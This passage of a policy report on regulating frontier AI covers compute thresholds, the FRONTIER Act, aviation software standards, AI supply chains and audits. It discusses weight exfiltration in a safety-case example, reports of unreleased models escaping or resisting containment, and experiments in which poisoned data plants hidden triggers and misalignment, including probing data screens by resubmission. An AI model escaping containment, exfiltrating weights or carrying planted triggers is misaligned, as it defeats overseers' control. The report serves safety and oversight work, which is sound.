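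Another option is to count all the computing power a company uses for research, however it divides the work among models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues for restricting this total. The argument uses Ryan Greenblatt's formula, in which progress in AI software is proportional to *L*⁰·⁵⁵ × *C*⁰·⁴⁵, where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is research computing. If AI agents multiplied a laboratory's labour by ten and its computing stayed the same, progress would speed up about 3.5 times. If computing also grew tenfold, progress would speed up tenfold. The exponents are rough, but the idea has some merit because small training runs can add up to a large research programme. The FRONTIER Act's spending test already covers part of this research, since it counts spending on training, modifying and evaluating models, including models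 that never go on sale.

### Uses

The EU's AI Act also regulates by use, and it defines "high-risk" systems through two lists. The first covers existing product-safety laws. AI used as a safety component in a lift or a medical device is high-risk if the product itself needs an outside assessment. The second names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, policing, migration, and courts and elections. Within each area, the Act specifies which uses are high-risk, such as ranking job applicants or assessing someone's creditworthiness.

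These lists cover harms that a compute threshold would miss. A laptop that performs a trillion operations a second could train a simple program to score loan applications in three hours, using about 10¹⁶ operations. That is one ten-billionth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, but a bank could use the program to unfairly reject thousands of applicants.

But the Act exempts a system in a listed area if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human decision. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people. The maker first decides whether its own system is exempt, which gives it a reason to describe a program that ranks job applicants as one that only sorts their paperwork. The regulator therefore needs to check how employers use the program.

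Lists of uses work badly for general-purpose models. An employer may ask a chatbot to rank applicants even if its developer never offered it for that purpose, and a model may break out of a test environment, which is not a use any customer bought it for. The EU therefore applies its lists to finished systems and its compute threshold to models, which is a sensible division. Regulators who already know hiring, lending or medicine can judge products in their own fields, leaving a specialist agency free to focus on frontier models.

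### Duties of the company and duties for each model

Once a law covers a developer, some duties should apply to the company as a whole and others to each model. Security and whistleblower protection are company-wide duties, which an auditor can check once a year however many models the company releases. Testing should be required for each model, because a clean result for one is weak evidence about its successor.

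The FRONTIER Act follows this division but uses its compute threshold at both levels. If a company trains one model above 10²⁶ operations and seven below, the first model makes it a frontier developer, but it must publish a report only on that model, and its safety framework need not cover the other seven. This pattern is realistic, given Kaplan's disclosure. It would be better to use computing power to decide which companies the law covers, and capability to decide which of their models need a report.

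Anthropic's proposal goes part of the way. A covered developer would publish a "system card", a document on a model's abilities and tests, when it releases a covered model that is materially more capable in a risk area than any it has released before. It would also publish one if it released a model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater ability. Minor releases would need no new card. (How to treat changes to a model that has already passed is a separate problem, which certification of upgrades has to solve.)

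### Training, internal use and release

A law must also state when each duty begins. Most product law applies from the point of sale, because an unsold lift in storage cannot hurt a passenger. An AI model can do damage before it is sold, because its developer may give it tools and a network connection and put it to work inside the company for months.

The strongest models are now often ones that nobody outside the developer can use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources who described internal debates at the two companies. They said that unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some people in the field want to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The sources are anonymous,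 but Anthropic's own charts support the claim about capability. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese outlet 机器之心, reports that the charts show internal models from August, September and November 2026, none of them released by early December. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model.

A rule that applied only from release would have required nothing for any of the three. It would also reward secrecy, even though, as an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If a public launch required months of assessment and internal use required none, a company could use its best model for its own research and sell weaker ones. The public would lose the product but still bear the risk that the model escaped or that somebody stole it.

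Duties under the FRONTIER Act begin at different times. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model above the Act's threshold. A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether to use a model internally and whether to release it, and must send the government a summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months. Verifiers must assess internal use at the very large companies. But a developer doesn't have to publish a report on a model until it makes the model available to outsiders, and sharing it with them mainly for development or evaluation does not count. A company could stretch that exception by letting a thousand customers try an early version and calling the trial an evaluation, so officials should limit the size and length of such trials.

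The quarterly summary may also come too late. A model put into use the day after one summary could run for three months before it appears in the next, and the Hugging Face incident showed that a model can do harm before release. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam responded to the incident by pushing for new language on containing models. Requiring companies to send the government a short notice before they first give a new frontier model access to their real systems would remove most of this delay.

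Developers could fairly object that they train many experimental models, and that filing for each would create a lot of paperwork and give regulators very little information. A compute threshold excludes most of these experiments. Anthropic suggests also limiting its six-monthly risk reports to internal models that are substantially riskier than the ones it serves to customers. That seems a reasonable filter for full reports, but a six-monthly schedule is too slow for the first notice, and the company would decide what counts as "substantially riskier". Outsiders working inside the company could check that judgement, and Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to allow this.

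Duties could begin even earlier, before training. An assessor could not yet test the model's abilities, but could check whether the company's security would stop a thief and whether its test environment would contain a model stronger than the last one. Tests of dangerous abilities, and of whether staff can monitor the model, should come before the company uses it internally for real work. Safeguards against misuse by customers can wait until release.

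## Standards for how AI software is developed

Besides defining which companies it covers, a law has to specify how they should build their systems. Aviation has thorough standards for developing ordinary software. Some parts of them also work for AI, but a standard for trained models would have to replace the rest.

### Aviation's software standard

Aircraft makers usually get regulators' approval for their software by following DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts the standard as one way to show compliance, but not the only one. A company that chooses to use the standard must follow it in all applicable respects.

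Engineers begin by asking what would happen to the aircraft if the software failed. The answer determines the software's level, which determines how many objectives it must meet, such as showing that tests cover every requirement.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
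| B | Serious or fatal injuries, or a crew struggling to fly | 69 | 18 |
| C | Much less margin for safety, or much more work for the crew | 62 | 5 |
| D | Slight inconvenience or extra work | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Most of the extra rigour at level A comes from independent checking. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but 30 of its objectives require someone other than the person who wrote a piece of work to check it.

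The central discipline is tracing, which means documenting how each requirement leads to code and how the code leads back to the requirement. Suppose that an aircraft's thrust reversers, which slow it on the runway, must never deploy in flight. Engineers turn this into a software requirement that the reversers deploy only if the wheels are carrying weight and the pilot has pulled the lever. They then write more detailed requirements, such as which sensor to read and how often, and finally the code. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains that at level A the company must document the links between all four layers in both directions. If a line of code can't be traced to a requirement, the assessor records a fault, even if the line works.

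Engineers write tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests run. Level C software needs tests that run every statement. At level B, the tests must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition can change the decision by itself. For the thrust reversers, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the wheels loaded, and one with only the lever pulled. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 such tests, far fewer than the 1,024 possible combinations. If the tests never run some of the code, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

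Other industries have similar standards. ISO 26262, for cars, sets four levels according to how bad an injury could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and whether the driver could still avoid harm. IEC 62304, for medical devices, has three classes based on possible injury. Under both standards, developers must write down requirements, test against them and control changes, with more work required when a failure could do more damage.

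### What carries over to AI

Much of an AI company's software is ordinary code, written by people or AI agents, that gathers data, runs training, logs what a model does and controls who may download its weights. An assessor could hold the program that controls downloads to something like level A, because it has few requirements and a failure could let someone steal a dangerous model.

Model weights need different treatment from ordinary software, and *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya et al., 2024) adapts NIST's general software guidance to cover them. It recommends storing weights as carefully as source code and allowing only indirect access to them. It also recommends keeping reward models, which score a model's answers during training, separate from the model and its data. It advises developers to track components,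 data origins and versions of the tools that prepare data and train the model, and to document the whole training process.

Booth and colleagues also recommend publishing a cryptographic hash for each model, which is a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. A certification scheme could hardly work without something like it, because an assessor needs to know that the model in use is the one that passed.

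Training records are less conclusive than a history of code changes. If a model starts giving dangerous advice, the records may show that the company added a new set of examples the week before, but not which weights are responsible. Repeating the training may not produce the same model, because small differences in the order of calculations can build up. Booth and colleagues accept that developers cannot track every aspect of data collection, processing and training, and tell them to document the gaps.

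They rate protecting weights as a high priority and archiving the records of each release as a low one, which makes sense for cybersecurity, their purpose. A certifier should rate archiving as a high priority, because without records nobody can investigate a failure or check a developer's account of how it made the model.

Booth and colleagues also describe their recommendations as a starting point, not a checklist, and expect organisations to omit what does not apply. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) is a later draft update to the underlying software guidance. To use either document as a certification standard, regulators would have to decide which recommendations are compulsory and what evidence would satisfy each one.

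### Where the aviation method fails

Tracing every behaviour to a requirement is difficult with machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, lists the assumptions behind existing aviation standards: people design software for other people to understand, and its code traces back to functional requirements. Neither holds for machine learning, so a requirement such as "do not help anyone build a weapon" can't be traced to specific lines of code. Zietsman adds that many models pick their words partly at random, so repeating a test may give a different result.

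Code coverage is even less useful for testing language models. The program that runs a model is fairly short and repeats the same arithmetic for almost any input, so a single prompt such as "hello" may execute nearly all of it. The developer could then report close to 100 per cent coverage without having learned anything about how the model handles a request for help making a nerve agent.

Aviation's replacement standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is still a draft. According to Zietsman, it replaces a complete list of requirements with a complete description of the conditions in which the system will operate. It also replaces code tracing with data and model tracing, and exact behaviour with statistical limits on error. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes two cycles of work. In the first, engineers design and validate the model,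 and in the second, they implement it and verify it on the actual hardware.

SAE International and EUROCAE limit the first edition of their draft standard to models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. They also forbid its use above level C, which rules out systems whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. Their joint committee began work in 2019 and received about 1,800 comments in one ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists publication targets of 31 December 2026 for the standard and June 2027 for a paper on the gaps that reinforcement learning would create.

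An AI regulator therefore cannot simply adopt ED-324. Developers of frontier models rely on reinforcement learning, and the FRONTIER Act concerns incidents that kill dozens of people, which belong at level A. But the cap is worth copying. If the evidence supports using an AI system only where mistakes are tolerable, the certificate can limit it to those uses. Engineers can sometimes go further by surrounding a model with simpler, verifiable software. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites a review of such techniques, including formal proofs and monitoring in operation, which found that no single technique is sufficient at every level of severity.

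Zietsman proposes applying aviation's discipline to the written instructions that steer a model rather than to the model itself. These instructions stay fixed between edits, so an assessor can check whether they define success, explain how to verify the results and list the changes that would require a new review. This would be an improvement at little cost. However, Zietsman is promoting his own framework, and a model may ignore even perfect instructions.

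### Management standards

Some standards cover how an organisation manages AI, not how its models behave. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, requires a company to have a system for managing AI, with policies, named people in charge, risk assessments, internal audits and a way to correct problems. An outside body can certify that the company meets the standard. But the company largely decides how much risk to accept, so one certified developer could release models that another would withhold.

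The EU is writing standards with more legal weight. If a company follows a "harmonised" standard, the authorities presume that it meets the parts of the law the standard covers. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the first one for the AI Act on 19 October 2026. That standard, EN 18286, covers quality management for makers of high-risk systems. It came more than two months after the high-risk duties were originally due to apply, which helps explain why the EU postponed them.

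Private organisations draft these standards, and companies have good reason to take part because the standards can decide what the law means in practice. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in how they are developed. The request is reasonable, because when a legislature writes "appropriate accuracy" into a law, it leaves a committee to decide what accuracy is appropriate, and the public should be able to find out who sat on that committee.

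### What a safety framework must contain

The FRONTIER Act would make large developers write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. Under the bill's text, the framework must explain how the company:

- incorporates widely accepted standards and methods for reducing risk;
- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and tests each model against them;
- uses the results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally;
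- brings in outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards;
- updates the framework, and decides when a change to a model calls for new disclosure;
- secures unreleased weights;
- finds and responds to serious incidents;
- makes sure that its own staff follow the framework.

This list mostly requires companies to explain their practices rather than meet a set level of performance. For example, a developer must identify a threshold for help with biological weapons, but the list doesn't specify what that threshold should be. A company could choose one that no model will reach for years, test diligently against it and pass its yearly audit, which checks whether the company has "substantially complied" with its own framework. Only the very large developers would also have a licensed verifier judge whether the framework is adequate.

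The bill would partly remedy this by requiring the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. The department could use this power to require a standard set of thresholds. It could also add basic software practices, since the list includes security for weights but not code review, version control or records of training runs.

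### A safety case for one claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear regulators have long required them. Safety cases are attractive for AI because a developer can use whatever evidence fits the system, without claiming to have a requirement for every behaviour.

Suppose a company wants to use a new model internally for 90 days. It claims that the model will not get a working copy of its own weights out of the company's network during that time. It argues that a full copy would take 200 days, because the weights take up 2,000 gigabytes and all traffic from the model's computers passes through one gateway, which lets out no more than 10 gigabytes a day. As evidence, it supplies the gateway's settings, a month of traffic logs, and a report from hired hackers who spent two weeks looking for another way out and found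 none.

A good assessor would soon notice that engineers can often compress weights to a quarter of their size with little loss of ability, and that the resulting 500 gigabytes could be copied out in 50 days. The company can fix this mistake by lowering the limit to 2 gigabytes a day, which raises the time to 250 days. The weakest part of the argument is then the assumption that the gateway is the only exit. The hackers' report supports it, but the model has 90 days instead of two weeks and may be better at hacking than they are. The assessor might therefore ask for a physical inspection of the cables, or for a test in which another copy of the model looks for exits under close supervision.

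A safety case helps the assessor see which parts of the developer's argument to test. It is shorter than a pile of test results and probably more informative. But the developer writes the case and wants it to succeed, which invites wishful thinking. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard, although the military had a safety case for it. An official inquiry found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe. An assessor of AI should assume the system is unsafe and look for flaws in the developer's argument.

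### Rules on process and rules on outcome

A process rule specifies the work a company must do, such as testing every model before using it internally. An outcome rule requires a result but lets the company choose the method. For instance, a regulator might require a model to refuse 99.9 per cent of a hidden set of dangerous requests.

Outcome rules, like the performance standards that Carnahan and Phelps prefer for water pipes, are better when someone can measure the outcome. A pipe that bursts in a pressure test fails, however good its paperwork is. But nobody can run such a test for an AI catastrophe. A regulator that wanted fewer than one catastrophe per century could not wait for the data, and a developer can train a model to pass a known test without making it any safer in other situations.

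Process rules apply before anything has gone wrong, but a company can do all the prescribed work badly, or do it well and still release something dangerous. The rules also become outdated. NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. A rule that required only a fixed list of checks before release would not cover this ongoing work.

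A sensible standard would use both numerical limits and process requirements. The limits should apply to failures common enough to count, such as leaking customers' data or obeying instructions hidden in a web page. For catastrophes, the law has to rely mainly on process requirements, with a safety case in which the developer explains why its work should be enough. ED-324 similarly sets objectives for how developers work and thresholds for how well the model performs.

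### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The FRONTIER Act sets one outcome standard for the largest companies. Their licensed verifiers must judge whether safeguards are adequate to ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

There is a good case for weighing a model's risks against its benefits. A rule that allowed no catastrophic risk would ban every capable model, including one that might help cure diseases or find flaws in a hospital's computers before a criminal does. Regulators approve drugs that occasionally kill people because the drugs save many more.

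Two competent verifiers could reach opposite decisions about the same model, even if both expect it to bring benefits worth $20 billion a year and both think the worst plausible incident would kill 100,000 people. If they value each life at $10 million, the incident would cost $1 trillion, so the model passes if the yearly chance of the incident is below 2 per cent. One verifier might put the chance at 0.1 per cent, for an expected loss of $1 billion a year, and approve the model, while the other puts it at 5 per cent, for an expected loss of $50 billion, and refuses. No test available today could show which of them is right.

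Verifiers may disagree about the benefits too. A new model might do $20 billion of useful work, of which an older, safer model could have done $18 billion. Compared with the older model, its benefit is only $2 billion, and it now fails if the probability of harm is above 0.2 per cent. The bill does not specify which comparison to use. It also requires each applicant for a verifier's licence to propose its own benchmarks and methods, so verifiers are likely to reach different verdicts on the same company.

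The test also lets large benefits justify large risks, which is a more serious problem than disagreement between verifiers. If the benefits were $200 billion a year, even the pessimistic verifier would have to approve a system with a 5 per cent yearly chance of causing 100,000 deaths. A company could also leave out a cheap safeguard if the benefits were large enough without it. The comparison with drugs fails here because a patient usually gets both the benefit and the risk, whereas much of the benefit of an AI system would go to the company's customers and shareholders, and many of the people killed would be neither.

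Congress could improve the test by adding a limit on risk that applies however large the benefits are, and a duty to take every reasonable precaution even when risk is below that limit. British workplace law already uses the standard of reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The Commerce Department could act without waiting for Congress, using its power over minimum requirements for assessments to set the assumptions verifiers share, such as which older model to compare against and what to infer from a test with no failures. It could also give two verifiers the same evidence, have them work separately and compare their verdicts. If they often disagreed, a company's approval would depend largely on which verifier it had hired.

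Verifiers are much more likely to agree about process, because they can check a company's records to see whether it tested a model before giving it to staff.

### Code written by AI

AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers, including code used to train and guard the next models. Booth and colleagues treat human-written and AI-written code the same because they assume that developers will check all code before using it. That assumption was easier to make in 2024. If an engineer can carefully review 2,000 lines a day but directs AI agents that produce 20,000, a full review would take ten engineers for each one directing agents.

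The code may also look better than it is. *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (Underhill, 2026) reports that AI-written code remains vulnerable despite near-perfect syntax. Veracode sells security software and profits from this finding, but the finding is consistent with how people review code, since clumsy code makes reviewers more suspicious than tidy code that lacks a permission check.

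Companies can use other AI models as reviewers, and at this volume they have little choice. But aviation's rule that authors may not check their own work needs to be applied more strictly here. Suppose a writer leaves 100 flaws in a program and each of two reviewers misses 10 per cent of them. On average, one flaw gets through if the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, but ten get through if both reviewers are copies of the same model and miss the same flaws. A standard should therefore require the reviewing model to come from a different developer, or at least require the company to measure how often the two models miss the same planted flaws.

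Aviation rules also require engineers to qualify a tool before relying on its unchecked output, which means showing that the tool is dependable enough for the job. A coding model could not qualify on the usual evidence, for the same reasons that any large model is hard to certify. But if the code has an exact requirement, the model can supply a mathematical proof that the code meets it. A small, trusted program can then check the proof, so engineers don't need to trust the author of either the code or the proof.

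Most code will never have such a proof, so companies should save their human reviewers for the parts where a flaw would do the most harm. These include the programs that control access to weights or monitor a model's behaviour, the logs an investigator would need, and the tests used to decide whether a model may be released. In the safety case above, the gateway's limit of 2 gigabytes a day is probably a single line in a settings file. A person should read that line every time it changes, particularly if the model behind the gateway proposed the change.

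## Checking data, components and suppliers

Development standards cover the work a company does itself, but most AI products also contain much work done by others. Imagine a small firm that sells insurers a program for handling travel claims. The program reads a claimant's emails and receipts and can approve payments of up to £500. The firm started with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and trained it further on 40,000 old claims from a data broker. It added open-source libraries, which are free code packages for common jobs such as reading a scanned receipt. A connector lets the model send orders to a bank's payment service, and the model runs on rented chips in another company's data centre. A fault in any of these could send money to the wrong people.

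### How aviation controls parts

In the United States, an aircraft part generally counts as approved if the government has accepted both its design and the maker's production system, according to *Aircraft Parts Documentation* (2023), a presentation by ASA, a trade association of parts suppliers. A company with approval to build aircraft must be able to check that its suppliers' parts match the approved design. The FAA's *Detecting and Reporting Suspected Unapproved Parts* (2016) encourages these companies to visit suppliers before choosing them. It advises buyers to use distributors who can trace each part to an approved source, and to be wary of very low prices or an apparently unlimited supply. When a part arrives, an inspector should compare its serial number with the order and look for signs of tampering or earlier use. The inspector should set any suspect part aside, ask the supplier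 about it, and report it to the FAA if doubts remain.

Some of these controls would work well for AI. The hash that Booth and colleagues recommend publishing for each model can serve as its serial number. One check of a model file covers every identical copy, whereas inspectors have to sample bolts from a large delivery. The equivalent of setting a suspect part aside would be running a new model or library on an isolated computer, without access to payments or customers' data, until someone has tested it. A public body would need to collect reports so that other firms hear about a doctored dataset before they buy it.

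Aviation's practice of approving designs and factories is harder to copy. It suits chips, which come from factories with drawings and production records, but no drawing specifies what a dataset of 40,000 insurance claims should look like. A regulator could instead approve a data supplier's procedures, by checking whether the supplier records where each file came from, who labelled it and who could have altered it. When a developer gathers text from millions of web pages, though, there is often no supplier to approve.

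Aviation's paperwork has weaknesses too. The FAA strongly encourages a standard airworthiness tag for new parts, but ASA's *Approved Parts and Their Documentation* (2025) notes that the tag is technically optional. The British Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud* describes how a trader called AOG Technics sold over 60,000 engine parts with forged certificates between 2019 and 2023. Its director doctored genuine certificates on a home computer and invented quality managers to sign documents. The fraud continued until an airline asked the manufacturer Safran whether a certificate was real.

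Digital signatures would make this kind of forgery much harder. The original maker signs each record with a secret key, and any buyer can check the signature without contacting the maker. But a valid signature shows only who issued a record and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the part is sound, and the FAA warns that even an approved part can be defective.

### A bill of materials for AI

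A software bill of materials lists the components in a program, with their versions and origins. In July 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners in other countries published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which updates a US list from 2021. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) notes that these elements apply to all software but that AI systems may need more.

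In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) had already proposed seven groups of additions for AI. The claims firm's list might look like this, where "Heron 2" is an invented name for the open-weight model.

| Group | The firm's entry |
|---|---|
| The list itself | Version 3, dated 1 December 2026, with the firm's digital signature |
| System | Takes in emails and scanned receipts; sends payment orders to the bank's service |
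| Models | Claims Model 1.4, with hash; adapted from Heron 2, with hash |
| Datasets | 40,000 past claims from a data broker, with hash; includes medical details. Heron 2's original training data: unknown |
| Infrastructure | Receipt-reading library 4.1; software that runs the model; link to a list of the hardware |
| Security | Access controls; filter for instructions hidden in receipts; link to a database of known flaws |
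| Performance | Score for resistance to manipulation; uptime |

If someone discovers a flaw in version 4.1 of the receipt-reading library, the firm can search its list and learn within minutes that its product is affected. For models, the entry on ancestry is especially important because further training changes the weights and therefore the hash. Claims Model 1.4 has a different hash from Heron 2, so if researchers found a hidden fault in Heron 2, searching for its hash among the models in use would miss every product that uses an adapted version.

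The bank's payment service is the hardest entry to keep accurate, because the bank could change it overnight without the firm noticing. A certifier should require the firm to arrange to be told of such changes and to repeat its tests after each one. Entries marked "unknown" are also useful, because they show the certifier where to look harder.

The G7 list is voluntary. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group accepts that a bill of materials is not enough without tools that use it, such as scanners for known flaws. The group considered an entry on how much a system may decide by itself, but left it out. A certifier should add that entry, because a flaw does more damage in a program that pays claims than in one that only drafts replies.

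### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software that can connect to other devices or networks, makes some of these practices compulsory. Its rules for the bodies that will assess products took effect on 11 June 2026, and a duty to report flaws that attackers are exploiting took effect on 11 September 2026. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027.

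Under the Act, manufacturers must exercise due diligence when they use other people's components, including free ones. They can check whether a component carries the CE mark (its maker's declaration that it meets EU rules), whether it gets regular security updates, and whether public databases list any flaws in it. They can also run security tests, and riskier components need more checking. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must tell whoever maintains it, deal with the flaw in its own product, and share any fix it develops.

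The manufacturer must also draw up a machine-readable bill of materials, and keep a technical file with its risk assessment and test reports for at least ten years. It doesn't have to publish the bill of materials, but must give it to the authorities if they need it to check compliance.

These rules leave gaps for AI. The bill of materials need only cover "top-level dependencies", the components that a product uses directly. The claims firm would have to list its receipt-reading library, but not the packages inside that library. The Act also defines the bill as a record of components included in the product's software. Training data shapes a model's weights but is not normally shipped with them, so a manufacturer could plausibly leave it out. The European Commission can specify what the bill must contain, and should require the G7's entries on models and datasets.

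The Act is also limited to cybersecurity. Its recitals say that makers of high-risk AI systems should consider data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful training examples. But if the claims program misjudged honest claims without an attacker's interference, other laws would have to deal with the error.

### Defects that inspection misses

Training data is hard to inspect because a dataset can do harm even when no single example looks wrong. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, a model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model came to prefer owls after training on them. Misalignment, a tendency to act against the developer's intentions, can spread in the same way through harmless-looking data. The effect occurred only when both models shared the same base model. An assessor should therefore ask which model wrote any AI-generated data and which base model that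 model came from.

Saboteurs may also be able to get harmful data past a safety screen by submitting it repeatedly. Each rejection could help them learn what the screen detects, and they could adjust the data until it passes. Certifiers should therefore keep the details of their screens private and limit how often a supplier can resubmit rejected data.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a defect that appears only when suspect data is mixed with good data. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests that all contained the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second model trained on them alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists, which the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the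 mixture, the second model answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

Longer training does not explain the result, because the same number of training steps on the suspect lists alone produced no German. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean data provides a contrast. The suspect lists always combine the number task with the name Michael, so they give no way to tell which of the two is linked to German. The clean lists show that the task alone has nothing to do with German, which leaves the name.

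The researchers found a smaller effect with harmful behaviour. They used examples of an AI gaming the test of its work, each with a trigger instruction. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers about 7 per cent of the time when given the trigger, roughly the same as before training. When the suspect examples made up a fifth of the data, the rate rose to 16 per cent. It did not rise when an ordinary instruction replaced the trigger. The models were small, and the effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the suspect data, so it will not appear in many mixtures.

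### What acceptance tests should include

A company might test a delivery of data by training a small model on it and looking for bad behaviour. Clarke and colleagues' result means a batch could pass this test and still corrupt a product once the company adds its own clean data. Testing a sample with a higher share of suspect data doesn't help either. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the German answers were most common when 30 per cent of the lists were suspect, and disappeared when all of them were. A certificate for a dataset is therefore weak evidence about products trained on it, so assessors have to test the finished system too.

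But tests of the finished system can miss a trigger that nobody thinks to try. If the trigger is one word out of 50,000 and the testers try 500 words at random, they have a 1 per cent chance of finding it. In the German experiment, testers who left the name out of their questions would have found nothing.

Origin records improve those odds. The effect in the German experiment depends on a feature that the suspect data has and the clean data lacks. If the developer has recorded which examples came from which supplier, testers can search for words that are common in one supplier's data and rare elsewhere, and try those first. "Michael" would have ranked near the top in such a search. A subtler trigger, such as a style of writing, would be harder to find. If a fault appears after release, the same records help the developer find all other models trained on the same batch and retrain them without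 it.

A certifier should require both origin records and tests of the finished system, because a supplier can lie about where data came from or unknowingly pass on data that somebody else has poisoned. The certifier should also use the records to choose some of the tests.

### Who answers for a faulty part

The company that sells the finished product should answer to customers and regulators for all of it, including the parts it got from others. The European Union largely takes this approach. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must handle flaws in every component of its product, and it takes responsibility for the product's compliance when it declares that the product complies. A separate directive makes manufacturers liable for damage from unsafe products even if they were not at fault.

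This is fair to the people who suffer the damage. If false claims cost an insurer £2 million, the insurer shouldn't have to work out which of the claims firm's forty suppliers was to blame. The firm chose the components, connected the model to a bank, and could have set the payment limit at £50 instead of £500.

The objection is that a ten-person firm can't properly inspect a model that cost $200 million to train. The model's developer knows far more about the training data and is better able to repair the weights. So the developer should be responsible for what only it can know or control, such as the accuracy of its records, the weaknesses it has already found, and any dangerous abilities that frontier AI laws require it to test for. If the data broker lied about where the old claims came from, the claims firm would compensate the insurer and then recover the money from the broker. The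 law should also stop large suppliers from using contracts to shift their share of responsibility onto small customers.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, anyone who substantially modifies someone else's product and puts it on the market takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected part, or for the whole product if the change affects its overall security. Further training can change weights throughout a model, so a company that retrains one will often struggle to argue that it affected only part of the product.

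### When the supplier has gone

The Cyber Resilience Act places few duties on groups that publish a model's weights and then disband or stop answering emails. It generally does not treat publishing free, open-source software as a commercial activity if the maker earns nothing from it, and a website does not become a distributor merely by hosting the files. Organisations that give open-source projects sustained support have light duties, such as keeping a security policy and cooperating with the authorities, but a group that publishes once and leaves is not one of them. Some open-weight models may not qualify as open source under the Act, which requires openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it.

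A certifier has the most influence before the developer releases the model's weights. If a frontier AI law covers the developer, the certifier can demand a bill of materials, a signed hash and test results. It could also require the developer to deposit its training records with a public body, so that investigators could still consult them if the developer closed.

After a model is published, the certifier may be able to deal only with the integrator. The claims firm should have to keep its own copy of the exact weights it tested, in case the download changes or disappears, and should test the model as if its origin were unknown. It also needs a repair plan, because the Act requires manufacturers to handle flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Weights are much harder to patch than code, so the firm may have to replace an abandoned model. If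 it has no workable plan, the certificate should allow the program to recommend payments but require a person to approve them.

Firms that depend on the same abandoned model could share the cost of testing it. The Act allows the Commission to set up voluntary security attestations for open-source software, and developers, users or public bodies could pay for them. If a thorough assessment cost £400,000 and 200 firms shared the cost equally, each would pay £2,000, though each would still have to test its own adapted version.

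## How an audit is done and what it can show

Standards for software and its components do little good unless someone outside the company checks that the company follows them. Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework that it will test each new model for hacking ability before staff use it for real work, and that its public chatbot will refuse to help with cyberattacks. An auditor has to find out whether the company keeps both promises.

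### The procedure

The auditor first turns each of the developer's promises into a claim that evidence could contradict. "Refuses to help with cyberattacks" becomes a claim that one model, identified by its hash and running with certain filters and tools, gives a defined kind of help in fewer than, say, one in 1,000 attempts. Brundage and colleagues warn that developers keep many models at once, including research versions and variants for particular customers. An auditor can assess the flagship product correctly but miss a riskier model that only staff use, so it helps to get the full list of models before agreeing which to examine.

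The auditor and the company then agree in writing what the auditor may see, how to store it and who will settle disputes. Brundage and colleagues suggest independent mediation, so that arguments over access don't hold up the work. They also want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company withholds something without a good reason.

Next the auditor reads test reports, release checklists and records of who approved what, and interviews the people who did the work. The checklist might date the hacking tests to 3 March, while an engineer remembers using the model on company code in February. The auditor can check the server logs to find out which is right.

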